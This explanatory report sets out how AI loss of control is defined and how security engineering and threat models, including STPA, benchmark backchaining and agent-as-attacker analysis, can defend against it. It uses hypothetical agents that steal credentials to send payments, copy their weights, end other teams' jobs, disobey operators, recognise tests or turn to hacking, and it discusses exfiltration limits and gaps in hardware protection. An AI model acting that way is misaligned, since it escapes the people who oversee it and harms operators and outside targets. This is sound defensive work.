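# Who can build defences against loss of control of AI? Security engineering, threat models and the institutions behind them

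## What do loss of control, security engineering and threat modelling mean?

Loss of control, in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), is a state in which an AI system acts outside human control and its operators cannot readily prevent, contain or reverse what it does. The concern has grown with the spread of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks of many steps by running code, browsing the web or operating other software. A chatbot that goes wrong produces a bad answer. An agent that goes wrong may delete a database, spend money or break into somebody else's computer. Between July and October 2026 four large developers disclosed roughly thirty cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, by the count of a security executive in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

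Two older disciplines supply many of the tools for defending against loss of control of AI. Security engineering means building systems that stay dependable despite malice, error and bad luck. Threat modelling means identifying what needs protection, from whom, and how harm could occur. Both developed around banks, armies and computer networks, where the adversary was a person. Applying them to AI is partly a technical problem and partly an institutional one, because the companies that build and sell AI systems know them best but do not hold public authority.

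### Three definitions of loss of control

The Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society. Its 2026 edition describes loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control" (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). This definition allows for almost any cause, including people gradually ceding control, a system actively undermining the measures meant to restrain it, or somebody deliberately releasing a highly autonomous agent.

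*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, focuses instead on the operator. It describes loss of control as a system diverging so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. This definition and the Singapore one usually agree, but they can differ in unusual cases. If a government lawfully chose to hand more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody could run its offices without them, the Singapore wording would cover it, because it includes ceding control passively. The institute's wording might not, because no system would have broken an authorised constraint.

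The institute also places loss of control at the end of a scale. Level 0 is normal operation, Level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. At Level 5, the control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work. Only Level 5 seems to be loss of control as the institute defines it, and even Level 4, where the harm is already measurable, counts as a warning. The institute calls full loss of control hypothetical, and Bengio and colleagues judged in July 2026 that current systems could not yet cause it.

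American federal agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI", because the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September, orders them to. The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, so an "SI agent" in an American government document is an AI agent. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans define, which would include a program that recommends films. The definition may change, because the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new one.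 Researchers meanwhile use "superintelligence" to mean something different, AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work.

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of agents. The practices centre on what the agencies call an "SI control incident", or control incident for short. According to the National Law Review, this is an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for defining the task's scope or securing human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

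Under this definition, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. The word "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by an attacker as well as those directed by the operator. If an outsider hides a command in a web page and the agent carries it out (a trick called prompt injection), the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it does not count as a control incident. The TechRadar article calls this a blind spot, which is a fair complaint from a victim's point of view, since the damage is the same either way. The exclusion makes sense for studying loss of control because it isolates the cases where the departure came from the agent, though in the first hours of an incident nobody may know which kind it is.

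Suppose a company uses an agent to reconcile its invoices. The agent may prepare payments, but only a clerk may send them. The agent finds a stored bank password, logs in with it and pays a supplier €40,000 to clear a discrepancy. An alarm goes off, staff stop the agent and cancel the password within the hour, and the bank recalls the money. This is a control incident because nobody told the agent to send money, the sum was significant, and the payment broke a rule that kept a human in charge. The agencies' own examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The incident is not a loss of control in the Singapore sense, because staff had a clear and quick way to regain control. It is also not one in the institute's sense, because the operator could still constrain the agent and undo the result.

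The same breach would become a loss of control if, before the alarm, the agent copied its own model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to rented servers that the company could not identify, and the copies kept running there. Staff could switch off the agent they knew about, but they would have no clear way to stop the copies.

Some legislators define loss of control much more broadly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, counts a system behaving contrary to human instruction or operating beyond its intended scope as a "loss-of-control scenario". Read literally, that definition covers the night-time payment and many software bugs.

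A more basic complaint is that all this writing defines loss but not control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, propose that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control always belongs to someone in particular, at a particular level. In the example, the clerk lost control of one payment while the company kept control of its accounts. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, if AI disrupts what they are trying to do.

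The point about holders and levels is useful, but the definition as a whole is too wide for deciding who should guard what. Chin and colleagues accept that, by their definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. For defences, the relevant holder is the operator and the relevant level is the running system, so the question is whether the people responsible for that system can stop it, confine it and undo its effects.

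### Security engineering

The standard textbook of the field is *Security Engineering* (third edition, 2020) by Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist. His definition of the field covers malice, error and mischance, which suits AI agents rather well. An agent that oversteps its task may have no malice in the human sense but still act as purposefully as a human attacker, so defences have to work whether or not malice is involved.

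Anderson divides good security engineering into four parts that have to work together. Policy is what the system must achieve, which in the invoice case is that no money leaves without a person's approval. Mechanisms, such as passwords, access controls and encryption, enforce the policy. Assurance is how far one can rely on each mechanism and on all of them together. Incentives are the motives that guards have to do their job properly and that attackers have to defeat the system.

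Keeping the parts separate makes it easier to find what went wrong. Anderson gives the example of airport screening before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hijackers got knives aboard even though the screeners did their job, because the policy at the time wrongly allowed blades of up to three inches. The company with the invoice agent had a sound policy but neglected a mechanism called least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. Least privilege would have kept the bank password out of the agent's reach.

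Assurance is the hard part with AI systems. Bengio and colleagues divide it into verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification meets people's needs. Testing can do each only partly. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, and according to the Singapore Consensus, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour. These limits have led to interest in safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case at least forces its writer to state the argument's assumptions.

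Incentives are easy to overlook because they are not part of the machine. If the manager who decides whether to remove that stored password also earns a bonus for closing the books quickly, the fix will probably wait. A recurring finding in the economics of security, a field Anderson did much to found, is that systems fail when the people who could protect them are not the ones harmed by the failure. Much of the argument about who should guard against loss of control is about this problem.

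### Threat models, protocols and insiders

A threat model has five parts. The assets are whatever needs protection. The actor is the person or thing that might do harm, and the access is what that actor can reach at the start. The routes are the sequences of steps that lead from that access to the harm. The assumptions are everything the analyst takes for granted.

For the invoice agent, the assets are the company's money and the logs and off switch that keep staff in charge. The actor is the agent itself. It has access to the invoice system and anything else the network leaves open, and it can reach the money by using the stored bank password. The company had assumed that no such password was stored where the agent could find it. The assumptions are usually worth reading first in someone else's threat model.

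In AI policy, "threat model" often refers more narrowly to an account of how human attackers might use AI. Bengio and colleagues use it this way when they discuss cyber misuse. In a threat model for loss of control, the AI system is the actor rather than a tool. Threat models also become outdated, because an assumption that held for last year's agent may not hold for its successor. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the security agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations to introduce agents incrementally and to keep assessing them against evolving threat models.

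A protocol is a procedure that several parties agree to follow. Under the payment rule, for example, the agent prepares a payment, the clerk checks it and the bank releases it. Protocols let parties who do not fully trust one another get something done, but they can fail even when every party performs its step. If the clerk checks only a summary that the agent wrote, the second approval adds little. Organisations can also have protocols between them, such as an agreed order in which a developer, a cloud provider and a government agency alert each other to an incident.

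An insider threat is the danger from an actor who already has legitimate access. Walls and passwords do little to stop insiders, so employers rely on background checks, splitting sensitive tasks between people, and the fear of dismissal or prosecution. An AI agent resembles an insider because it needs credentials and permissions to do its work. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said that isolating a single computer may not contain an agent, since it can reach many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

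An agent also resembles an outside attacker who runs automated tools against thousands of machines at once, because one model can run thousands of copies in parallel, at any hour. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from the workshop's participants that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. An agent can have this scale and an employee's access from the start, whereas an outside attacker must first break in and a dishonest employee must recruit accomplices to do more than one person can.

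The usual safeguards against insiders work poorly for AI agents. An agent has no criminal record to check and no salary to lose. Splitting a task between two people works because they are unlikely to share the same fault, but two copies of one model share all their faults. Presumably for this reason, the American practices recommend checking the facts of an incident with humans and with models from a different family. However, an operator can record everything an agent does, restore an earlier version of it and rerun the situation that led to the failure, which no employer can do with staff. The rerun may not reproduce the failure, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. The NIST workshop listed this among the obstacles to investigation.

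### Capacity and mandate

A good threat model does not settle who should act on it. An organisation may have the capacity for a task, meaning the access, expertise and resources, without a mandate, meaning the legal or agreed authority, or the duty, to carry it out. A university laboratory might be able to find the flaw in the invoice agent and still have no right to enter the company that runs it. A ministry might have the right and employ nobody who can read the logs. Whether an institution will report honestly on what it finds is a separate matter again. That makes five tests:

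- Access: can the institution examine the system itself, together with its logs and safeguards? An evaluator with nothing but a public chat window cannot tell whether a developer's internal agents hold more permissions than they need.
- Expertise: does it have people who understand both AI models and the security of the systems around them? An accountant can confirm that a company has a shutdown procedure without being able to judge whether an agent could disable it.
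- Resources: does it have the staff, money and computing power to do the work at the pace of new releases? A team that needs six months to test a model will report on one that its developer has already replaced.
- Authority: can it require anything? NIST can recommend practices for control incidents, but they are voluntary, so a developer may ignore them.
- Independence: can it publish an unwelcome finding without suffering for it? A developer's own safety team may know the system better than anyone and still answer to the executive who wants to release it.

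Access to a model depends on engineering as well as permission. Bengio and colleagues describe an ideal arrangement where outside evaluators could test a model without direct access to its parameters, and the developer would not learn exactly which tests they ran. They consider secure infrastructure for outside scrutiny possible, but note that what developers have put in place falls short of what could exist. Until that changes, outside examiners will tend to find it hard to have both access and independence, because an examiner without legal powers depends on the developer's goodwill for further access.

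## How is a threat model for loss of control built?

There is no standard method for building a threat model of loss of control. Four published methods have different starting points: scenarios that other people have written, a diagram of who controls what, the mistakes an AI system makes in a test, and the assumption that the system is attacking the computers it runs on. Their results also differ. A scenario review gives a scale of how bad an outcome could be, while working back from test mistakes gives a list of permissions that an administrator could switch off the same day.

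A single example makes them easier to compare. Suppose an AI developer uses a research agent to find better ways to train its models. The agent proposes experiments, writes the code, runs it on a cluster (a large group of linked computers) and reads the results. The developer rents the cluster from a cloud provider, and several research teams share it. The agent can read some of the company's model weights, which it needs for its experiments, and it can download software from the internet.

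AI companies have recently begun to automate their own research in this way. One of the leading threat models for loss of control concerns this practice, according to *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) by Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception.

### Reviewing published scenarios

For Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues read 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, then applied three filters. First, a work had to contain a scenario, meaning either a detailed story of the events leading to an outcome or a detailed argument about how an AI system could cause it. Second, the scenario had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from a European code of practice, a US Senate bill and two international expert reports, which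 left 40 scenarios. Third, the outcome had to be specific enough for a rough estimate of its cost, which left 12.

Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Two more describe engineered pandemics, and two describe failures of critical infrastructure. The rest are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

Stix and colleagues sort the scenarios on two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set going. Repairing the damage afterwards does not count towards persistence. They use economic cost as a stand-in for both dimensions and convert it to a score on a logarithmic scale:

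score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of one dollar scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. From this scale they derive three degrees:

- Deviation is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. The limit comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.
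- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can still do it at a high cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow even after they take the systems offline.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The four extinction scenarios fall here.

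None of the 12 is a Deviation, and the cheapest, which costs about $30 billion, scores 71. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" should not cover small, containable failures. On their scale, the invoice agent's unauthorised payment of €40,000 and a research agent's waste of a weekend of computing time would both be Deviations.

Stix and colleagues gave each scenario the same dollar figure for severity and for persistence, so both axes of their graph show the same measurement. The scale therefore has no sensible place for an event that persists but does little damage. An example would be copies of the research agent running on computers that nobody can find, having so far done little harm, which is close to what most definitions mean by loss of control. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is also skewed, because it is easier to put a dollar figure on extinction than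 on a messier disaster. They give no probabilities. A review of this kind can show what experts worry about, but a gap below $30 billion may only mean that people seldom write scenarios about modest accidents.

Much of the underlying literature is also about motive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews published threat models, including Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that a model might come to understand its own situation and learn to do well in training without adopting its developers' intentions. Such an argument describes an actor and a reason to act, but a cluster's administrators can't use it to determine which storage the agent can read.

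Stix and colleagues deal with this by focusing on three things an operator can set today: the deployment context (what the system is for and where it runs), its affordances (its means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection) and its permissions (what it may do with those means). They list AI research among the high-stakes contexts. For the research agent, then, the review gives a reason to be careful and a rough idea of the worst outcomes, but the routes to those outcomes have to come from another source.

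### Drawing the system as a control loop

Engineers in safety-critical industries have used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for years to find hazards. It is based on STAMP, a theory of accidents developed by the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In this theory, accidents happen when a system's controllers fail to keep it within certain limits. Loss of control is therefore the basic event that STPA studies, even in systems without AI.

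Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted the method to AI. An analyst works through four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure. This shows who gives commands, what carries them out, what process they act on and what feedback comes back.
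3. Go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Someone may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or too short a time.
4. Explain how each unsafe command could come about.

Barrett and colleagues' main contribution is a table of prompts for the last step, which link features of AI to faults in the loop. One prompt is that the operators underestimate the system's capabilities. Another is that they know they should shut it down but the business depends on it.

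In one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag any plan for a bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. Human operators can update the agent, change the terms it looks for or take it out of service. They get feedback from samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and from threats they hear about in other ways.

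In one of the resulting scenarios, the operators tell the agent to always flag a certain term. The agent ignores the instruction because it works out that following it would flood the analysts with false alarms. The operators see the agent as disobedient and force the change through, which makes a missed bomb more likely. The fault was in what the operators believed about the agent. A search for broken parts would probably miss it, because the agent's judgement was sound and the operators followed their procedure.

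For the research agent, the controller might be an engineer on call, who can approve a job, pause it, cancel the agent's credentials or shut the agent down. The feedback consists of logs, charts of computer use and the agent's own reports. The engineer could fail to stop a harmful job, ruin another team's work by stopping a harmless one, stop the right job an hour late, or restart the agent before anyone knows what went wrong. Barrett and colleagues expect mistakes of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid, because AI systems can act much faster than people. The diagram also shows a weakness in the feedback, since an engineer who mostly reads the agent's reports is relying on the agent's own account to check its behaviour.

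The evidence that STPA works for AI is still thin. Barrett and colleagues found the method straightforward to apply, but the chat-monitoring case is hypothetical and they did not compare STPA with any other method. They cite an earlier analysis by Simon Mylius of a coding agent that might plant hidden weaknesses in a company's software. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

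They also acknowledge that their table covers only one human-controlled loop during normal operation. It does not cover groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves or change their own training, systems with no single controller, or controllers that are part human and part AI. The diagram also omits saboteurs and the managers and regulators above the operator. Unfortunately, a good deal of AI research involves these excluded cases. The agent on the cluster may work beside other agents and help to train its own successor, and the engineer on call may use another model to read the logs. STPA has ways of drawing more complicated structures, but the paper does not fill in the prompts for them.

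### Working back from wrong answers

An agency that wants to use an AI agent next month may not have time to map the whole system. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) propose a shortcut for defence and intelligence users. The agency runs the agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions written to resemble its real work, and identifies the questions it gets wrong more often than chance would explain. For each wrong answer, the agency lists the affordances and permissions the agent would need to act on it, then removes those that the right answer does not require.

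If W is the set of permissions the wrong answers need and R is the set the right answer needs, the candidates for removal are the permissions in W but not in R. Pistillo and colleagues present this as a way of applying least privilege.

Their example is a multiple-choice question about secret documents. An assistant holds 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing, with classification markings on only some of the lines. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. The assistant could mark every unmarked line top secret, mark every one unclassified, or include the unmarked lines in the summary as they are. All three are wrong, because the assistant would either restrict information that may not need restricting or risk showing the analyst top secret material. The right answer is to suggest markings for a person to check and to leave the unmarked lines out of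 the summary until that person has checked them.

Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that these answers might involve and remove two of them. The assistant may no longer edit the notes to add markings, and it may no longer write summaries that draw on unmarked lines. This blocks all three wrong answers and leaves the right one possible, provided the system enforces the restrictions.

The same reasoning works for part of the research agent's job. A test question might describe an experiment that needs more computers than are free, while another team is using some. The right answer is to ask for time in the queue. If the model answers that it would end the other team's job, the developer can remove the agent's permission to end jobs it did not start, since the agent does not need that permission for its work.

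But some permissions belong to both sets. The research agent has to write and run code to do anything useful, and it could also do harm that way, so subtracting one set from the other will never remove that permission. The method works best where useful and harmful actions need different permissions, which is truer of an office assistant than of a programmer.

Pistillo and colleagues present their question as an illustration and report no trial with real models. They also acknowledge the usual weaknesses of benchmarks, including narrow coverage and the chance that a model recognises the test. Recognition is a bigger problem here than in ordinary testing, because the agency uses only the model's mistakes to decide what to restrict. If a model answers correctly because it suspects a test, the agency won't find anything to restrict.

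### Treating the agent as an attacker

*AI Security Priorities* takes the opposite approach and assumes bad behaviour from the start. RAND, an American research institute, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, led this research agenda. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for threat models in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. The experts they consulted ranked this work fifth for cost-effectiveness.

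They mostly have in mind a directed attack, in which a dishonest employee, a criminal group, a foreign state or another AI system uses the agent against its own host. They add that most of the defensive work would also help against an agent that nobody had directed. Their threat model is therefore wider than the US agencies' definition of a control incident, which excludes actions that an attacker instructs. The wider version is more practical for someone defending a cluster, because the same logs and limits apply whether or not an attacker directed the agent.

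The proposed work begins with a catalogue of the ways an agent could attack. An analyst would sort the attacks by how the agent gets access and by their purpose, such as stealing data or disabling a service. The analyst would also record how an agent differs from a human attacker. An agent has the advantage in speed and numbers, but it cannot plug in a memory stick, follow somebody through a locked door or read a password in a paper notebook without human help. The analyst would then write separate threat models for different attackers and organisations, starting from a common core. Finally, security teams would stage attacks in controlled environments to see which safeguards work, and turn the results into standard tests.

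For the research agent, this means asking what it could reach if it tried, rather than what it is likely to do. A security team would list every file, credential and network connection available to the agent's jobs, including those that nobody meant to provide. The team would probably find some that are missing from the STPA diagram, because people draw diagrams of how they believe a system works.

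An AI agent can act with hostility without having a hidden goal. Gekker and colleagues cite research by Irregular in which agents with harmless tasks turned to offensive hacking when they met obstacles, in some cases without any malicious instruction. Orders to be creative and make sure the task got finished could be enough. The agenda discloses that Irregular sells security testing and stands to gain if more people worry about this behaviour. RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

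The main limitation is that this part of the agenda only describes what a good catalogue of attacks should contain, and the catalogue is still to be written. Assuming the worst also does little to help a defender decide what to do first. If the agent might attack everything, the defender still has to rank the assets, and the scenario review's attention to severity is useful for that.

### A threat model for the research agent

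The table applies these methods together to the agent on the shared cluster. It lists only broad routes, and a real threat model would break each into steps. The actor in every row is the agent, whether it has gone wrong by itself or is following an attacker's instructions.

| Asset | Agent's access at the start | Broad route to harm | Safeguard | Who holds the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Can read the weights used in its experiments | Copies of the weights leave the company | Limits on what the agent can read and on data leaving the network | Developer |
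| Training code for the next model | Can propose changes to shared code | A harmful change becomes part of the next model | Review by people who did not work on the experiment | Developer |
| Logs and shutdown controls | Its own jobs produce many of the logs | Staff lose sight of the agent or cannot stop it | Separate storage for logs and regular shutdown drills | Developer |
| The cluster and its other users | Runs code on shared computers | The agent's jobs interfere with computers or data outside its allotment | Separation between users, and the power to cut off an account | Cloud provider |
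| The boundary of a test | Works in a practice network during security tests | A test affects real systems because somebody set up the boundary wrongly | Checks before the test and a person with authority to halt it | Testing contractor |
| Other companies' systems | Can reach parts of the internet | The agent enters or disrupts a system whose owner never agreed to the work | The owner's access controls, monitoring and contact point for warnings | Outside target |
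| Public services and safety | None directly | The harm spreads beyond the companies able to contain it | Warnings to other organisations, emergency coordination and any legal power to intervene | Government |

The developer controls the safeguards closest to the agent and is the only organisation that can see most of what is in the table. The cloud provider can see that an account is using a lot of computing power, but it may not know whether that is an approved experiment. The outside target is in the worst position, because it was not asked to take part in the threat model and has to defend itself against an agent it may not know exists.

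The table depends on several assumptions. The developer assumes that the agent cannot alter the logs once they reach separate storage. The contractor assumes that the practice network has no forgotten connection to the internet. Both assume that the cloud provider will answer the telephone at any hour and believe the caller. Each assumption can be tested, and it is better to do this before relying on the safeguard than during an incident.

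### Changing capabilities and unknown motives

The main objection to all this work is that the actor changes. If the developer puts a newer model into the research agent, the permissions and the diagram stay the same, but the new model may be able to follow a route that its predecessor could not. Nobody can reliably say what goals the model has either, or whether it makes sense to say it has any. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, judging the risk depends partly on capabilities that could undermine control and partly on propensities, meaning how often and why a system uses them. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which capabilities are necessary for a loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, or how strong they would have to be.

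There is also very little evidence to check a threat model against. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can fully observe a loss of control only after it has happened. Bank robberies are common enough for a bank to compare its threat model with what robbers do, but there is no equivalent record for loss of control. It is still unclear which combinations of worrying behaviour would show that a system was approaching it.

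The usual reply is to assume a hostile actor and revise the threat model often. Assuming hostility deals with the problem of motive fairly well. If the weights cannot leave the network, it doesn't matter whether the agent tried to move them maliciously, because of a misunderstanding or on an attacker's instructions.

It deals with capability less well. A defender still has to decide how skilled the hostile actor is, because no cluster is safe from an attacker with unlimited skill. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have admitted they cannot yet defend themselves against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service. A developer that models its research agent as an equally skilled insider should expect to find that its defences fail. That finding is still useful. Barrett and colleagues make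 a similar point about very advanced systems, where an analysis may show designers that they could not control a planned system and so should not build it.

Assuming that an AI system is hostile can also draw attention away from people. The intelligence agency's operators made matters worse by overruling an agent that was right. An engineer may hesitate to stop the research agent because a product launch depends on its results. A threat model that contains only a hostile AI system will miss both problems. Chin and colleagues argue that the limits of humans matter more than the capabilities of AI systems, which helps correct this omission. The developer can measure how long its staff take to find and stop every job the agent has started without relying on any theory about the agent's goals.

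It makes more sense to revise a threat model after events such as a new AI model, a new tool, a wider permission or a near-miss than on a fixed annual schedule, which would be too slow for a product that may change several times a year. The warning levels that the Institute for Security and Technology proposes could also trigger a revision, for example when a behaviour known only from research appears in real use. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, warn that controls decay when nothing goes wrong, because staff become complacent and their understanding of the system goes out of date. They recommend regular audits and a formal check whenever somebody changes the system.

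Revisions also need evidence from the agent's daily work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", an agent that has absorbed a slightly wrong version of its organisation's goals, passes every test and departs from its instructions only in use. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true by definition, so it isn't evidence of how common these agents are, but it is a good reason to treat a clean test result as weak evidence and to read the logs.

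Revising the threat model frequently does not fully answer the objection. If a review takes two months and a new model arrives every six weeks, the threat model always describes an agent the developer no longer uses. The developer then has to speed up the review, delay the new model or give it less access until the review catches up. Delaying the model or limiting its access costs money.

### Why the work needs two kinds of specialist

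Gekker and colleagues recommend that machine-learning researchers and cybersecurity practitioners build these threat models together. The researchers know how models fail, how abilities appear as models grow, and how to measure both with evaluations and benchmarks. Security practitioners know how to examine a particular system, find where someone could attack it, and demonstrate that a weakness is real. Gekker and colleagues expect a threat model built without security practitioners to be too abstract to use, and one built without machine-learning researchers to be too narrow to anticipate how threats will change.

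Building a threat model for the research agent takes knowledge of both machine learning and security. A machine-learning researcher might test carefully whether the agent follows instructions and never notice that every job on the cluster can read the same shared folder. A security engineer would probably find the folder within a day, but might approve the agent after a week of good behaviour, as one might with a new employee, without knowing that a small amount of further training can change how it acts. The folder and the further training may each look acceptable to the person who knows about them, but they are dangerous together, because retraining could change the agent's behaviour while it still has access to the folder.

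## What can security engineering do against an AI system that acts outside its instructions?

Each safeguard against a misbehaving agent offers guarantees only under certain assumptions. The research agent on the shared cluster in the worked threat model would need several safeguards at once because no single one covers every route to harm.

### Permissions that expire

Under least privilege, an employee's access usually depends on a stable role. An accountant gets access to the accounts on the first day and keeps it until leaving the company. But an agent may exist for only a few minutes, do a different job each time and inherit all the access of the person who started it. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity, which lasts only as long as its task and carries only the permissions the task needs. The research agent's credential for one experiment might let it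 read one dataset, run jobs on 64 processors and write to one folder, and would expire when the experiment ended.

If the agent goes wrong or an attacker takes it over, the damage is limited to what that credential allows. The logs also become more useful, because each entry identifies a task and not just an engineer who had 40 agents running that afternoon. Both benefits depend on the system enforcing the credential's limits and on the agent being unable to get a second credential the way the invoice agent did.

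An agent's credential is hard to cancel early without checks that slow the agent down. If every machine checks with a central server before each action, staff can withdraw the agent's access at once, but the agent has to wait for the server every time. A signed token that lists the agent's permissions avoids the wait because any machine can verify the signature itself, but the token is harder to withdraw unless the machines also check for cancellations. Gekker and colleagues think those extra checks may be acceptable for agents, whose tasks typically last much longer than the exchanges between automated services.

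Some actions are risky enough to need a person's approval every time. Reviewers who face hundreds of requests a day, for work they did not start, are likely to start approving them without much thought. Gekker and colleagues therefore treat the reviewer's attention as the scarce resource. A good request would show its riskiest part first and let the reviewer check the summary against the raw data. They also suggest letting an agent act before approval and undoing its work if the reviewer refuses, which works for a file edit but not for a sent email.

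### Isolation and network access

An AI agent cannot send data out of a network that has no outside connection. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, apply this idea to a whole AI company. The outer layer of their draft design is a research network with no link to the internet. Inside it are "weight enclaves", groups of computers with direct access to the weights of the most capable models. The enclaves run only software that staff have tested and signed, and researchers may not write and run code in them interactively. Experiments designed by AI models run outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges, so research can move quickly without full human review of every program.

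Under this design, the research agent's model would run in an enclave while its code ran elsewhere, and the agent could no longer download software from the internet. The guarantee is strong, but it depends on whether the builders have found every cable, radio and forgotten maintenance link. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists digital access to isolated networks among 38 ways of attacking an AI developer.

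Isolation is also better at stopping data from leaving than at keeping bad data out. The agent still needs papers, code and training data from outside, and any of them could carry hidden instructions. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff hold such material in a separate area and screen it, but they acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries.

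Many commercial agents cannot work behind an air gap because their tasks, such as booking flights, need the internet. For such an agent, restricted access usually means a list of permitted sites, and the agent can send data out through any listed site that accepts uploads.

### Logs, shutdown and restart

An agent cannot change records of its actions if they go straight to storage it cannot write to. RAND recommends protecting monitoring logs in hardware when the likely attackers are state-sponsored groups. Gekker and colleagues want each log entry to link an action to the agent's configuration, its permissions at the time, the model version and the people supervising it. Protected logs can still be incomplete or inaccurate, because they miss events that bypass the logging system and preserve any misleading account the agent gives of its own work.

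To shut down an AI agent, staff cancel its credentials, cut its network access, stop its jobs and halt any further training. They may then return to an earlier version of the model. These steps work only on copies that staff know about, on machines they control, and only if somebody on duty has the authority to take them. The earlier version must also be sound, and last month's version will not be if the fault entered during training six months ago.

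In its general catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of requiring two approvals when safety needs an immediate response. So it makes sense to let one person stop an agent but require two to restart it, at least one of whom did not work on the experiment. Before restarting the research agent, those two people would want to know how it got the access it misused. They would also replace every credential it could have seen and rerun the original situation in a sealed environment to test the repair. If nobody can find the cause, they should restart the agent with fewer permissions or not at all.

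### Hardware protection for model weights

None of these safeguards apply to a copy of the model running on somebody else's computers, so the weights need their own protection. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. If the limit were 100 kilobytes per second, copying one terabyte of weights would take nearly four months, even if nobody noticed the attempt. The same connection could still carry about 100,000 characters of plain text every second, which is plenty for most research results.

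The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. If someone compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, copying them out would take 12 days. A password or a harmful command would get through in a fraction of a second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely disruptive.

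Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them. The chip decrypts them only inside an isolated area that even the machine's administrator cannot read, and it can prove cryptographically to another computer which code it is running. This protection depends on the chip, and Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate general-purpose processor. Commercial products also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, and they do not stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data.

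Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, a secure weight module, which would store the model's weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case with a minimal interface to the outside. They expect a complete module to be several years away. Even a perfect one would not stop outsiders from asking the model many questions and training an imitation on its answers.

### Formal verification

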